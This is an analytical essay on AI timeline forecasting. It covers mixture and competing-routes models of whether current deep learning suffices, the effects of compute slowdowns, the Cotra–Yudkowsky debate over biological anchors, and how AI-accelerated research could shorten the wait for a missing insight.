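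Some press coverage made the result sound narrower or stronger than it was. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, although the question covered all current approaches. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to a panel of hundreds of researchers, which confuses the panel with the survey's respondents. Its headline also overstates the result, because someone can think that scaling is unlikely to be enough and still consider it the best way to make progress.

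Researchers' answers can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The AAAI survey predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently today.

### Why 95% and 76% are compatible

The 76% is a share of people, which is easy to mistake for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with its expert panel. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had developed most like a scenario of rapid progress. The institute presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected its report after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert would answer 23% if they were sure that the panel would split 23 to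 77, and so saw no chance that a majority would choose the rapid scenario. An expert would also answer 23% if they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it.

The AAAI result is consistent with a wide range of average probabilities. If "unlikely" and "very unlikely" cover everything below 50%, and the other 24% of respondents would have given 50% or more, the average could be anywhere from 12% (if all the doubters meant 0% and everyone else meant 50%) to nearly 62% (if the doubters meant just under 50% and everyone else meant 100%). The median would be below 50% either way, but the survey doesn't show how far below.

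Forecasters can also give a higher probability on Barnett's question because a new kind of neural network would still count as deep learning. Someone who gives current approaches only a 25% chance of being enough, and expects no rival method to succeed first, can still answer 95% if they think there is a 93% chance that whatever is missing will build on neural networks. If they put that chance at 80%, their answer would be 85%, which is the Metaculus mean.

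Many of the AAAI respondents would probably answer Barnett's question with a probability below 95%. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning, and 24.8% thought at least three quarters. These respondents could answer 95% only if they thought a system that was at least half symbolic would still be "based on" deep learning.

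So the two groups probably disagree, even allowing for the different questions they answered. AAAI's community includes many people who have spent their careers on methods other than deep learning, and 79% of those who answered the reasoning questions considered the topic relevant to their own research. These researchers may know more about what neural networks can't do, or they may overrate the methods they work on. Metaculus forecasters choose their questions, and people who follow deep learning closely may be more likely to pick this one. Asking the same people both questions, with a probability for each, would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

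## How the weight sets the median, the tail and the chance of no arrival

Forecasters who disagree about p can publish the same median, and forecasters who agree about p can publish very different dates. Both follow from the formula for a mixture model with two branches:

F(t) = p × S(t) + (1 − p) × N(t)

Here t is the number of years since the forecast, and F(t) is the overall probability that TAI has arrived by then. S(t) is the probability of arrival within t years if the current paradigm is enough, and N(t) is the same probability if new insights are needed. Suppose p is 80%, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of TAI within six years if current methods are enough and a 13% chance if they are not. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.13, or about 43%.

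The formula averages probabilities, and averaging dates instead gives the wrong median. If the branches have medians of 6 and 30 years and weights of 80% and 20%, the weighted average of the medians is 10.8 years, but the median of the mixture can be much earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose each branch has a constant hazard rate. If current methods are enough, the chance of arrival is 10.9% a year, which gives a median of 6 years. In the new-insight branch, it is 2.3% a year, which gives a median of 30 years. The probability of arrival within t years is S(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/6) in the first branch and N(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/30) in the second.

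| p | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 20 | 8.7 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 26 | 12.1 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 36 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 70 | 26.0 |
| 0% | 30.0 | 100 | 43.3 |

Lowering p from 90% to 50% delays the median by five and a half years and the 90th percentile by about 44. Most early arrivals come from the faster branch, so a modest cut in its weight delays the median only a little. The 90th percentile moves much more because the faster branch has little probability left to contribute by then. At p = 80%, there is a 10% chance that TAI hasn't arrived after 36 years, and the new-insight branch accounts for 8.7 of those 10 percentage points.

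The 90th percentile therefore depends heavily on how long a missing insight would take, which is the part of the forecast people know least about. If the median of the new-insight branch were 60 years instead of 30, the overall median at p = 80% would rise from 7.6 to 8.0 years, while the 90th percentile would rise from 36 to 61. The difference matters little to someone planning for the next decade.

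### When the new-insight branch never arrives

Some forecasters give the new-insight branch no dates, or assume, as Cotra did in 2020, that it brings no TAI this century. The simplest way to model this is to set N(t) to zero, so that F(t) = p × S(t). With p at 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when S(t) reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which takes about 8.5 years. To reach 90%, S(t) would have to be 112.5%, which is impossible, so this forecast has no 90th percentile. If p were 50% or less, it would have no median either.

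The mean is also undefined if there is any chance of no arrival, however small, because some of the waits being averaged never end. This is a good reason to report percentiles.

The curve climbs to 72% after 20 years and 77% after 30, then levels off just under 80%. The gap between this plateau and 100% is the probability that TAI never arrives. We can read p off the height of the plateau only if TAI always arrives when current methods are enough and never arrives when they aren't. Suppose p is 80%, war or a permanent ban prevents TAI in 5% of the worlds where current methods are enough, and nobody ever finds the missing insight in half of the worlds where they aren't. The probability that TAI never arrives is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14%, and the curve levels off at 86%.

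Whether the new-insight branch takes 30 years or forever makes little difference in the short run. At p = 80%, the chance of TAI within five years is 37% if the branch takes 30 years and 35% if it takes forever. Within 30 years, the chances are 87% and 77%.

### What waiting does to the forecast

In the version where the branches have medians of 6 and 30 years, a p of 80% means that current methods are enough in 800 of 1,000 possible worlds. After ten years, TAI has still not arrived in 252 of those 800 worlds and in 159 of the other 200. Current methods are enough in 252 of these 411 remaining worlds, or 61%. So a forecaster who has learned only that TAI hasn't arrived in ten years lowers p from 80% to 61%.

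| Years without TAI | p | Chance of arrival in the next year | Median further wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 9.2% | 7.6 |
| 10 | 61% | 7.6% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 39% | 5.6% | 15 |
| 30 | 20% | 4.0% | 22 |

The overall hazard rate falls even though each branch's rate stays constant, because the slower branch makes up a growing share of the worlds where transformative AI has not yet arrived. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) explains the same effect in batches of parts that fail at different rates.

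The last column of the table shows why forecasters can move their predicted date for TAI later without contradicting themselves. Someone who now expects to wait about eight years would, after ten years without TAI, expect to wait another ten.

If the faster branch had a median of 20 years instead of 6, ten years without transformative AI would lower p only from 80% to 78%.

The hazard rate can also rise. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in each. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%, because fewer drawers remain. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

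AI forecasts can work like the desk if current methods have a limited range of compute left to try. Suppose that if current methods are enough, TAI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next twelve years, and that otherwise it never arrives. The faster branch still has a median of six years. After ten years without TAI, p falls from 80% to 40%, but the chance of arrival in the next year rises from 6.7% to 20%. With a constant hazard in the faster branch, p would fall to 56% and the chance of arrival in the next year would fall from 8.7% to 6.1%. A forecaster can therefore lose confidence in deep learning and, without contradiction, think TAI is more likely to arrive in the next year than it was in any earlier year.

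### Slower growth in compute

A forecast can have a long tail even if the forecaster has no doubts about current methods. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel noted that developers had been increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, and argued that limits on chips, power and money would prevent such growth after this decade. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements. Patel concluded that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030.

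Others expect the slowdown at about the same time. *What happens if we have another AI winter* cites an Epoch AI analysis that found that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be technically feasible by 2030. Beyond that, power needs would jump to more than 40% of US electricity. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected compute growth to start slowing in about four years. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also doubts that spending on compute and research can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. It adds that AI might by then be able to sustain or accelerate its own progress, which would make the spending slowdown matter less.

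Slower compute growth can produce a long tail even for a forecaster who is certain that current methods are enough (p = 100%). Suppose this forecaster doesn't know how much more compute is needed, and gives each of the next ten orders of magnitude a 10% chance of being the one that produces TAI. While compute grows fourfold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, the probability that TAI has arrived rises by about 6 percentage points a year. If growth drops to 1.6-fold a year after five years, the probability then rises by only about 2 points a year. The slowdown moves the median from about 8 years to 15, and the 90th percentile from 15 years to 35.

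Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the size of such delays for METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. In the long run, efficiency then grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, a compute slowdown slows growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

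From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, with the time horizon doubling every seven months. In the model, this implies that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. The gains levelled off somewhat at the top of the range, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider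 the evidence decisive.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research so much that software progress no longer depends on extra compute. It also assumes that the relationship between compute and time horizon will continue to hold, so its delays come entirely from the slower growth of compute and none come from the need for a new insight.

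These results make it harder to infer a forecaster's opinion of deep learning from a late date. Astral Codex Ten describes current forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held by people who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless. That may fairly describe who holds such views, but a forecaster could also expect current methods to work, but only in the 2050s, when developers can afford enough compute.

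### The drop in Cotra's 2022 forecast

When Cotra updated her timelines in 2022, she gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The hazard rates below assume a constant rate within each period.

| Period | Probability added | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 2.2% |

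Several readers questioned the sudden drop after 2040. One pointed out that Cotra's figures implied only a 20% chance of TAI arriving in the decade after 2040 if it had not arrived by then, and thought the chance should be much higher. Another accepted that progress might slow because of limits on compute or a loss of interest in AI, but doubted that anyone could be so confident about when it would slow.

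Cotra replied that the drop might be reasonable. Spending on training was rising quickly from a low level, and she thought this could not last without TAI. By some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing the amount. The probability would then grow more slowly, though she was not sure how the numbers would work out. The reader who had calculated the 20% agreed that there would be a slowdown, but answered that uncertainty about when it would happen should spread the drop over many years. This seems right, particularly because Cotra's explanation allowed for a slowdown in the 2050s, while her figures drop in 2040.

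In a footnote, Cotra gave a different reason for a slow rise at the end of the curve. If most of the models that led her to expect TAI fairly soon were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, rough estimates that don't depend on a detailed theory of AI progress, and her probability would then climb very slowly to 75%. This works like a mixture model in which the slower branch applies if her reasoning is seriously wrong, including about whether deep learning is enough.

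A mixture of two constant hazards could not produce such a sharp drop, because its overall hazard falls gradually. The faster branch would need most of its probability before 2040. But Cotra called her numbers volatile, and other parts of the curve are uneven too. She put about 10% before 2026 but only 5% between 2026 and 2030, which one reader found "really weird". The curve's exact shape probably reflects how she rounded her intuitions as much as any theory.

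### Telling the two causes apart

Asking for the forecast in terms of compute instead of years can separate slower compute growth from doubt about methods. In the example with ten orders of magnitude, each one adds 10 percentage points both before and after the slowdown, so the forecast is a straight line when plotted against orders of magnitude of compute. If the forecaster doubts the methods, the curve flattens on that chart too, because more compute would not supply the missing insight.

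Cotra's reply implies that the drop in her forecast after 2040 would mostly disappear if compute kept growing fourfold a year indefinitely, though her footnote implies that some of it would remain.

Later events can also help us estimate p. Whitfill and colleagues predict that if compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons will halve too, so seeing both would give little reason to lower p. If progress stalls while compute grows as fast as ever, a missing insight becomes much more likely. But a stall in progress and a slowdown in compute growth may happen together, because investors who see disappointing results will pay for less compute. Less compute also means fewer experiments, which could delay the discovery of a missing insight.

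Scenarios often combine these causes. Bengio and colleagues include an OECD scenario in which progress stalls by 2030, and it lists diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to compute, a fall in investment and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs as causes. A forecaster who gives this scenario a 20% probability could still believe that current methods are almost certainly enough, if most of that 20% comes from the chance of a fall in investment.

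Deliberate delay, such as through regulation, can also lead to late dates. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* excludes it by forecasting what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Unlike the tail of an unconditional forecast, its tail therefore can't come from regulation.

### Why a median does not reveal p

Even the simplest mixture has three unknowns, p and the speed of each branch, so different combinations can give the same median. The table shows three combinations with constant hazards that give a median of 12.2 years.

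| p | Median if current methods are enough | Median in the new-insight branch | Overall median | Overall 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.2 years | (no weight) | 12.2 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 10.2 years | 30 years | 12.2 years | 47 years |
| 50% | 6.0 years | 30 years | 12.2 years | 70 years |

A 90th percentile narrows the possibilities only if the reader already knows the shape of each branch. Cotra's 2022 forecast gives four points on the curve, yet very different values of p can fit them. Suppose the new-insight branch has a constant hazard of 1% a year from 2022. Her figures would then fit a p of 50% if the chance of TAI, given that current methods are enough, were 22% by 2030, 57% by 2036, 83% by 2040 and 95% by 2050. They would fit a p of 70% equally well if those chances were 18%, 44%, 64% and 75%. With a p of 100%, the chances would equal her published figures.

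Cotra's other statements point towards a high p. Her 2020 model gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would work without an astronomical amount of compute, and in 2022 she said she had become modestly more confident in this. The level near 60% at which the curve flattens is therefore not her p.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to adopt a broad distribution over dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress.

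If both figures refer to roughly the same event, Ord's median is about 12 years away and his 90th percentile about 100. A constant hazard rate with that median would put the 90th percentile at only 40 years, so Ord must expect the rate to fall a great deal if TAI does not come soon. Doubt about deep learning is one possible reason, but averaging the views of experts who disagree about compute or regulation would also produce a wide range.

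A forecast with a low p can have a different shape. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40 to 45% over the following 45 or so, and a median of around 2075. The author thinks that researchers still lack some necessary ideas but does not know how many, and says that the near-term figure would be lower without an allowance for being wrong. The midpoints of these ranges imply a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year at first and 1.3% later. The rate rises because researchers need time to find the missing ideas. But someone with a high p could draw much the same curve if they expected the necessary compute to be unaffordable until the 2060s.

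## Whether a new paradigm means later or earlier arrival

In a two-branch mixture, a new paradigm matters only if the current one falls short, so a forecaster who doubts current methods gets later dates. But researchers might find something better while deep learning is still on course to succeed, and TAI would then arrive sooner than it would have with current methods alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) raises this possibility as an objection to Cotra's forecast.

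### Yudkowsky's objection

The essay is an imaginary dialogue between Yudkowsky and several forecasters, one of whom speaks for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no measurements of the other two.

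They can still predict a direction, because researchers rarely forget a method once they have it, so the resources needed to build something tend to fall. In about 2006, someone estimated the computation needed for AGI by adding up all the computation in evolutionary history, which came to roughly 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since cut about ten orders of magnitude from that figure. Yudkowsky grants that hardly anyone could have predicted gradient descent itself, but thinks people could have predicted that some method would need less computation than evolution. He also expected some method to need less than gradient descent on brain-sized networks, especially if the world had until 2050 to find it.

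This makes a median of 2050 harder to defend. If AGI arrives in 2025, developers may well use methods close to those of 2021, which would mean Cotra overestimated how much compute those methods need. If it arrives in 2040, they will probably have found a method that needs less compute and that she didn't model.

Cotra's model already halves the required compute every two to three years, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady reduction could capture the effect of new ideas. At Cotra's rate, he calculated, researchers could match GPT-2 using only pre-2017 techniques and about twice its compute, and could reach professional-level Go using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He didn't believe either of these implications. In 2006, networks with many layers could barely be trained, so researchers had no good way to use the extra compute.

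*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, reproduces chess data from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her report. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over a factor of 1,000. But software matters much more for matching the best programs of 2015, because the old programs basically can't be scaled up that far. A discount measured on old, easy goals will therefore be too small for goals that the old methods could never reach.

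### Competing routes

Yudkowsky's argument needs a different formula from the mixture. Let A(t) be the probability that current methods would produce TAI within t years if nobody found anything else. It allows for the chance that they are never enough, so it equals p × S(t), where S(t) is again the probability of arrival by then if they are enough. Let B(t) be the probability that a new paradigm would produce TAI within t years. TAI arrives as soon as either route succeeds, so if the routes are independent:

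Probability of no TAI within t years = (1 − A(t)) × (1 − B(t))

Since 1 − B(t) is never more than 1, adding the new paradigm can bring TAI forward but can't delay it.

Suppose p is 80%, and that within 20 years current methods have a 40% chance of producing TAI if they are enough, and a new paradigm has a 30% chance. A is then 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The probability of no TAI within 20 years is 0.68 × 0.70, or about 48%, so the probability of TAI is about 52%. A mixture with the same inputs gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 38%. The extra 14 points come from cases where current methods are enough but would take more than 20 years, and a new paradigm produces TAI sooner than that.

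The difference depends heavily on how fast the current route is. In the table, p stays at 80%, hazards are constant, and the new paradigm has a median of 30 years.

| Median if current methods are enough | Overall median with no new paradigm | Mixture | Competing routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8.5 years | 7.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 30 years | 42 years | 30 years | 17 years |

The choice of formula makes little difference to someone who expects deep learning to produce transformative AI within a few years. It matters most for estimates of about three decades, such as Cotra's.

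The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a shortage of chips or money would slow both. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued in reply to Yudkowsky that most progress comes from growing compute. In Alexander's summary of this view, new paradigms tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with them. If so, when compute is too scarce for deep learning to succeed, its successor may also be late. This makes the new paradigm a less reliable backup, though it still can't delay TAI.

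Pursuing both routes could delay transformative AI if work on one took people and chips away from the other. Developers may also put little effort into alternatives while scaling pays off, and begin a serious search only after progress stalls. New paradigms would then appear mainly in scenarios where current methods had failed, as the mixture formula assumes. A forecaster choosing between the formulas therefore has to judge how much of the search happens alongside scaling.

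### The case for delay

The Open Philanthropy character makes the good counterargument that needing a new paradigm could delay AGI. Deep learning may be unable to produce AGI, in which case the world would have to wait for an insight that could take decades. The new paradigm might also need more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning needs far more than earlier programs did.

Yudkowsky argues that the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast failed because the field changed methods. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it, and strong AI to follow, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's account, Moravec could not have known that the field would move to methods whose training takes millions or billions of times as much computation as running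 the finished program. Alexander thinks the example favours the Open Philanthropy character, since Moravec's date was too early and Yudkowsky was arguing that Cotra's was too late.

However, the example may be unsound. Readers who checked Moravec's book found that he expected a machine with the brain's computing power to cost $10 million by 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Some read him as predicting human-level machines around 2028, which may turn out to be a very good forecast.

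In the competing-routes formula, evidence that AGI requires a new paradigm lowers p, which lowers A(t) and delays arrival, while evidence that researchers are likely to find one raises B(t) and brings arrival forward. Yudkowsky both suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level and expected researchers to find something better.

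Yudkowsky's own dialogue includes an objection to that combination. If the path Cotra described would work, the computation it requires is an upper limit, and methods that need less can only make her dates too late. If the path would not work, her figure sets no limit, and her dates could be too early or too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated two claims. He maintained that estimates based on biology are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, and he said that his own view of the field led him to earlier dates than Cotra's.

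He gave one argument that Cotra's dates were too late. The computation needed for AGI lies somewhere between what it would take to rerun evolution and what it takes to run one brain, and it should fall towards the latter as knowledge grows. But he described this as a clever argument for people who insist on starting from biology, and refused to give a median year of his own. His claim therefore rested mostly on judgement that he didn't spell out.

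### Replies from Karnofsky and Christiano

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked an assumption the report does not make. Cotra had already allowed for competing routes to TAI, though informally and without a number. She wrote that by the time developers can afford one route, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one, which on its own would make her probabilities too low. She treated them as central estimates because other problems, such as a lack of suitable training data, could make them too high. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the very short term, around 2025, and to underestimate it by about 2075, when researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

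Karnofsky used the model only to bound the date. He argued that by about 2060 developers could afford enormous training runs and would have had 40 years to improve their methods, so he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived. He put the probability at 50% by then and about two thirds by 2100. These bounds are loose and depend on p. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT architecture was a strong contender for TAI, while Yudkowsky thought the architecture would probably fail.

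Karnofsky also expected less from new paradigms in the near term. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. AI had perhaps changed paradigm more often before 2012, but he attributed this to how little progress the field was making then. He saw no good reason to be confident that something new would dominate by 2040. In the formula, he gave B(t) a lower value for the next twenty years than Yudkowsky did.

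Christiano proposed a way to turn a bound on the computation needed for AGI into a probability. If people could build AGI with 10^43 operations but not with 10^23, he would start from a 50% chance that they could do it with 10^33. Spreading the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude gives each of them 5%, so the four just above 10^23 get 20% if the forecaster knows nothing else. If the upper limit were 20 orders of magnitude higher, each would get 2.5%. The upper limit therefore affects the forecast even if nobody will ever reach it.

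Another commenter found this wild, arguing that simulated evolution is useless with little compute, so the total compute it requires is no reason to expect success with a thousandth or a millionth as much. The commenter said neural networks might succeed with that little, but they are a different method with their own limits. Christiano replied that in ordinary computer science a very slow algorithm is often a sign that a much faster one exists, and that reductions such as from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine to him.

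The even spread is a reasonable starting point, and it usefully gives some probability to methods nobody has thought of, but it is a much weaker guide to dates. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander cites, compute increases by four orders of magnitude in about seven years. Reading Christiano's 20% as a probability of AGI within seven years assumes that researchers find the right method as soon as they have enough compute to run it. The even spread doesn't support that assumption, though Shulman's view of paradigms would.

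### How the prediction looked in 2026

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and concluded that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened. Models had mostly kept improving predictably with compute, as Cotra had assumed, but her dates were about twenty years too late.

The main reason was algorithmic progress. Alexander cites a report card by John Crox, which compares the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's model implied that effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times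 faster or slower depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks like this one. The chess data had shown a similar pattern.

Crox also put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. The update's median had been 2043, and with the measured rates the result was 2030. Correcting the pace of the current route was enough to produce a short timeline without adding a second route.

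Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with the structure of the argument, which was that AGI would come earlier than Cotra thought if deep learning succeeded quickly or if someone found a new paradigm first. Alexander judges that deep learning did succeed quickly. The direction of Yudkowsky's prediction was right, but this only modestly supports the competing-routes formula. Yudkowsky had doubted that scaling would get far, so much of his case for early arrival depended on a new paradigm, which hasn't appeared.

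His argument about costs held up better. In the 2021 essay he said that even an advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Algorithmic progress of 200% a year halves costs every seven or eight months. His example was mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of a network at a time. He did not expect it to succeed, but many of the leading open-weight models now use it.

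A LessWrong writer replied that Alexander had overlooked a shift that did happen. The writer estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before answering. The writer thought this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered how ability grows with compute, but admitted that it felt smaller than the move to transformers. One reader answered that the change had given developers about two years of progress almost for free, but that long answers soon cost more than hiring people.

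If reasoning models count as a new paradigm, they fit neither formula well. Developers built them on top of existing language models, so they sped up the current route instead of competing with it or replacing it after a failure. A forecaster could represent this by moving S(t) earlier and leaving B(t) unchanged.

The rejoinder also questioned whether averaging Cotra's hypotheses could ever have worked. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer within a factor of five. This breaks down if the error in one guess has no upper bound, as would be the case if current methods could never produce TAI no matter how much was spent. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to that kind of failure, so the objection is that nobody had grounds for choosing 10%.

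*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) summarises Yudkowsky's old reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", with "your timelines are too long" added only for people who insisted on a direction. A critic in the discussion doubted that Cotra's dates had held up worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In December 2022 he guessed that scaling ChatGPT would not produce AGI, and that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The critic read this, generously, as a median of late 2028, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy would have been about 2056. Yudkowsky's date will prove closer if such an AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint between the two.

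## When the missing insight arrives if AI speeds up research

AI that falls short of TAI may still do a good deal of research, so systems built with current methods could help people find the insight those methods lack. The wait could then be much shorter than past progress suggests. The mixtures so far leave out this possibility because they give the new-insight branch a constant hazard rate, as if people would keep looking for the insight at today's pace.

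A forecaster can allow for this by counting years of research instead of calendar years. Let h be the hazard rate of finding the insight per year of research at today's pace, and let m(t) be the research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster research proceeds with AI help than without it. In a calendar year when m is 3, researchers get through three years' worth of work. Adding up m over the calendar years gives the total research time, R(t), and the probability of arrival in the new-insight branch is:

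N(t) = 1 − e^(−h × R(t))

If AI doesn't speed up research, R(t) equals t and the hazard is constant again. In the formula, TAI arrives at the same time as the insight. A forecaster who expects developers to need two more years to build on the insight would shift the whole curve later by two years.

### A hazard rate for human research

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors" is one source of hazard rates. Davidson asked how likely AGI by 2036 should seem to someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who knew only how much effort had gone into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI.

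Davidson treated each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, this generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past successes and failures. Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is far too high for AGI in 1956. After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, Davidson chose 1 in 300 for the first trial, and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate a little, and after 64 such years it is 1 in 364, or about 0.27% a year, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

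This rate is for AGI as a whole, and by design it excludes everything AI systems have learned to do. Someone who thinks today's systems lack only one idea should use a much higher rate. The 2.3% a year in the earlier examples is more than eight times Davidson's central figure.

In another version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in all the AI research ever done as a trial. This raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, because the amount of AI research was growing by about 11% a year, faster than in most fields. This version also assumes diminishing returns. If AI suddenly made the research effort five times as large, the total would grow much faster at first, but its growth rate would then fall back towards 11% a year. Even a permanent fivefold increase would add only about 15 years of ordinary progress. To keep progress five times as fast, the effort would have to grow by about 69%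 a year.

### An insight that needs 20 years

Suppose the missing insight needs 20 years of research at today's pace. Suppose also that AI gives no help for three years, doubles the speed of research for the next three, and multiplies it by five after that. Researchers do three years' worth of work in the first period and six in the second. The remaining 11 years' worth takes 2.2 years, so the insight arrives after 8.2 years.

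If a shortage of compute for experiments limits research to twice its normal speed, the 17 years of work left after the first three years take 8.5 years, and the insight arrives after 11.5 years. If AI can't help with this kind of insight at all, the insight takes the full 20 years.

| Speed of research | Wait if the speed-up applies to progress | Wait if it applies only to effort |
|---|---|---|
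| 1, then 2, then 5 | 8.2 years | 10.6 years |
| 1, then 2 | 11.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 throughout | 20 years | 20 years |

The last column uses Davidson's diminishing returns, with the underlying effort growing by 11% a year. The difference is a good reason to check whether a published multiplier measures work or progress, because a company whose researchers each do twice as much work is not necessarily making progress twice as fast.

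When AI becomes really useful also matters more than how useful it eventually gets. A final speed of 10 instead of 5 would bring the insight forward by only 1.1 years, while a three-year delay in reaching 5 would postpone it by 1.8 years.

### How published models produce the multiplier

In Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, also for Open Philanthropy, the multiplier depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do. At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into a share of tasks. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. Automation then speeds up work on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute in the next step.

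If AI does half of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and get twice as much done. AI labour is also plentiful, so the automated half can expand much further. How much this helps depends on whether extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If AI automates a share x of tasks, Davidson's formula multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, with his best guess about how well tasks substitute for one another, at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Diminishing returns later erode these immediate gains. In his simulations, automation shortened the time it took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks automated by a factor of about 2.5.

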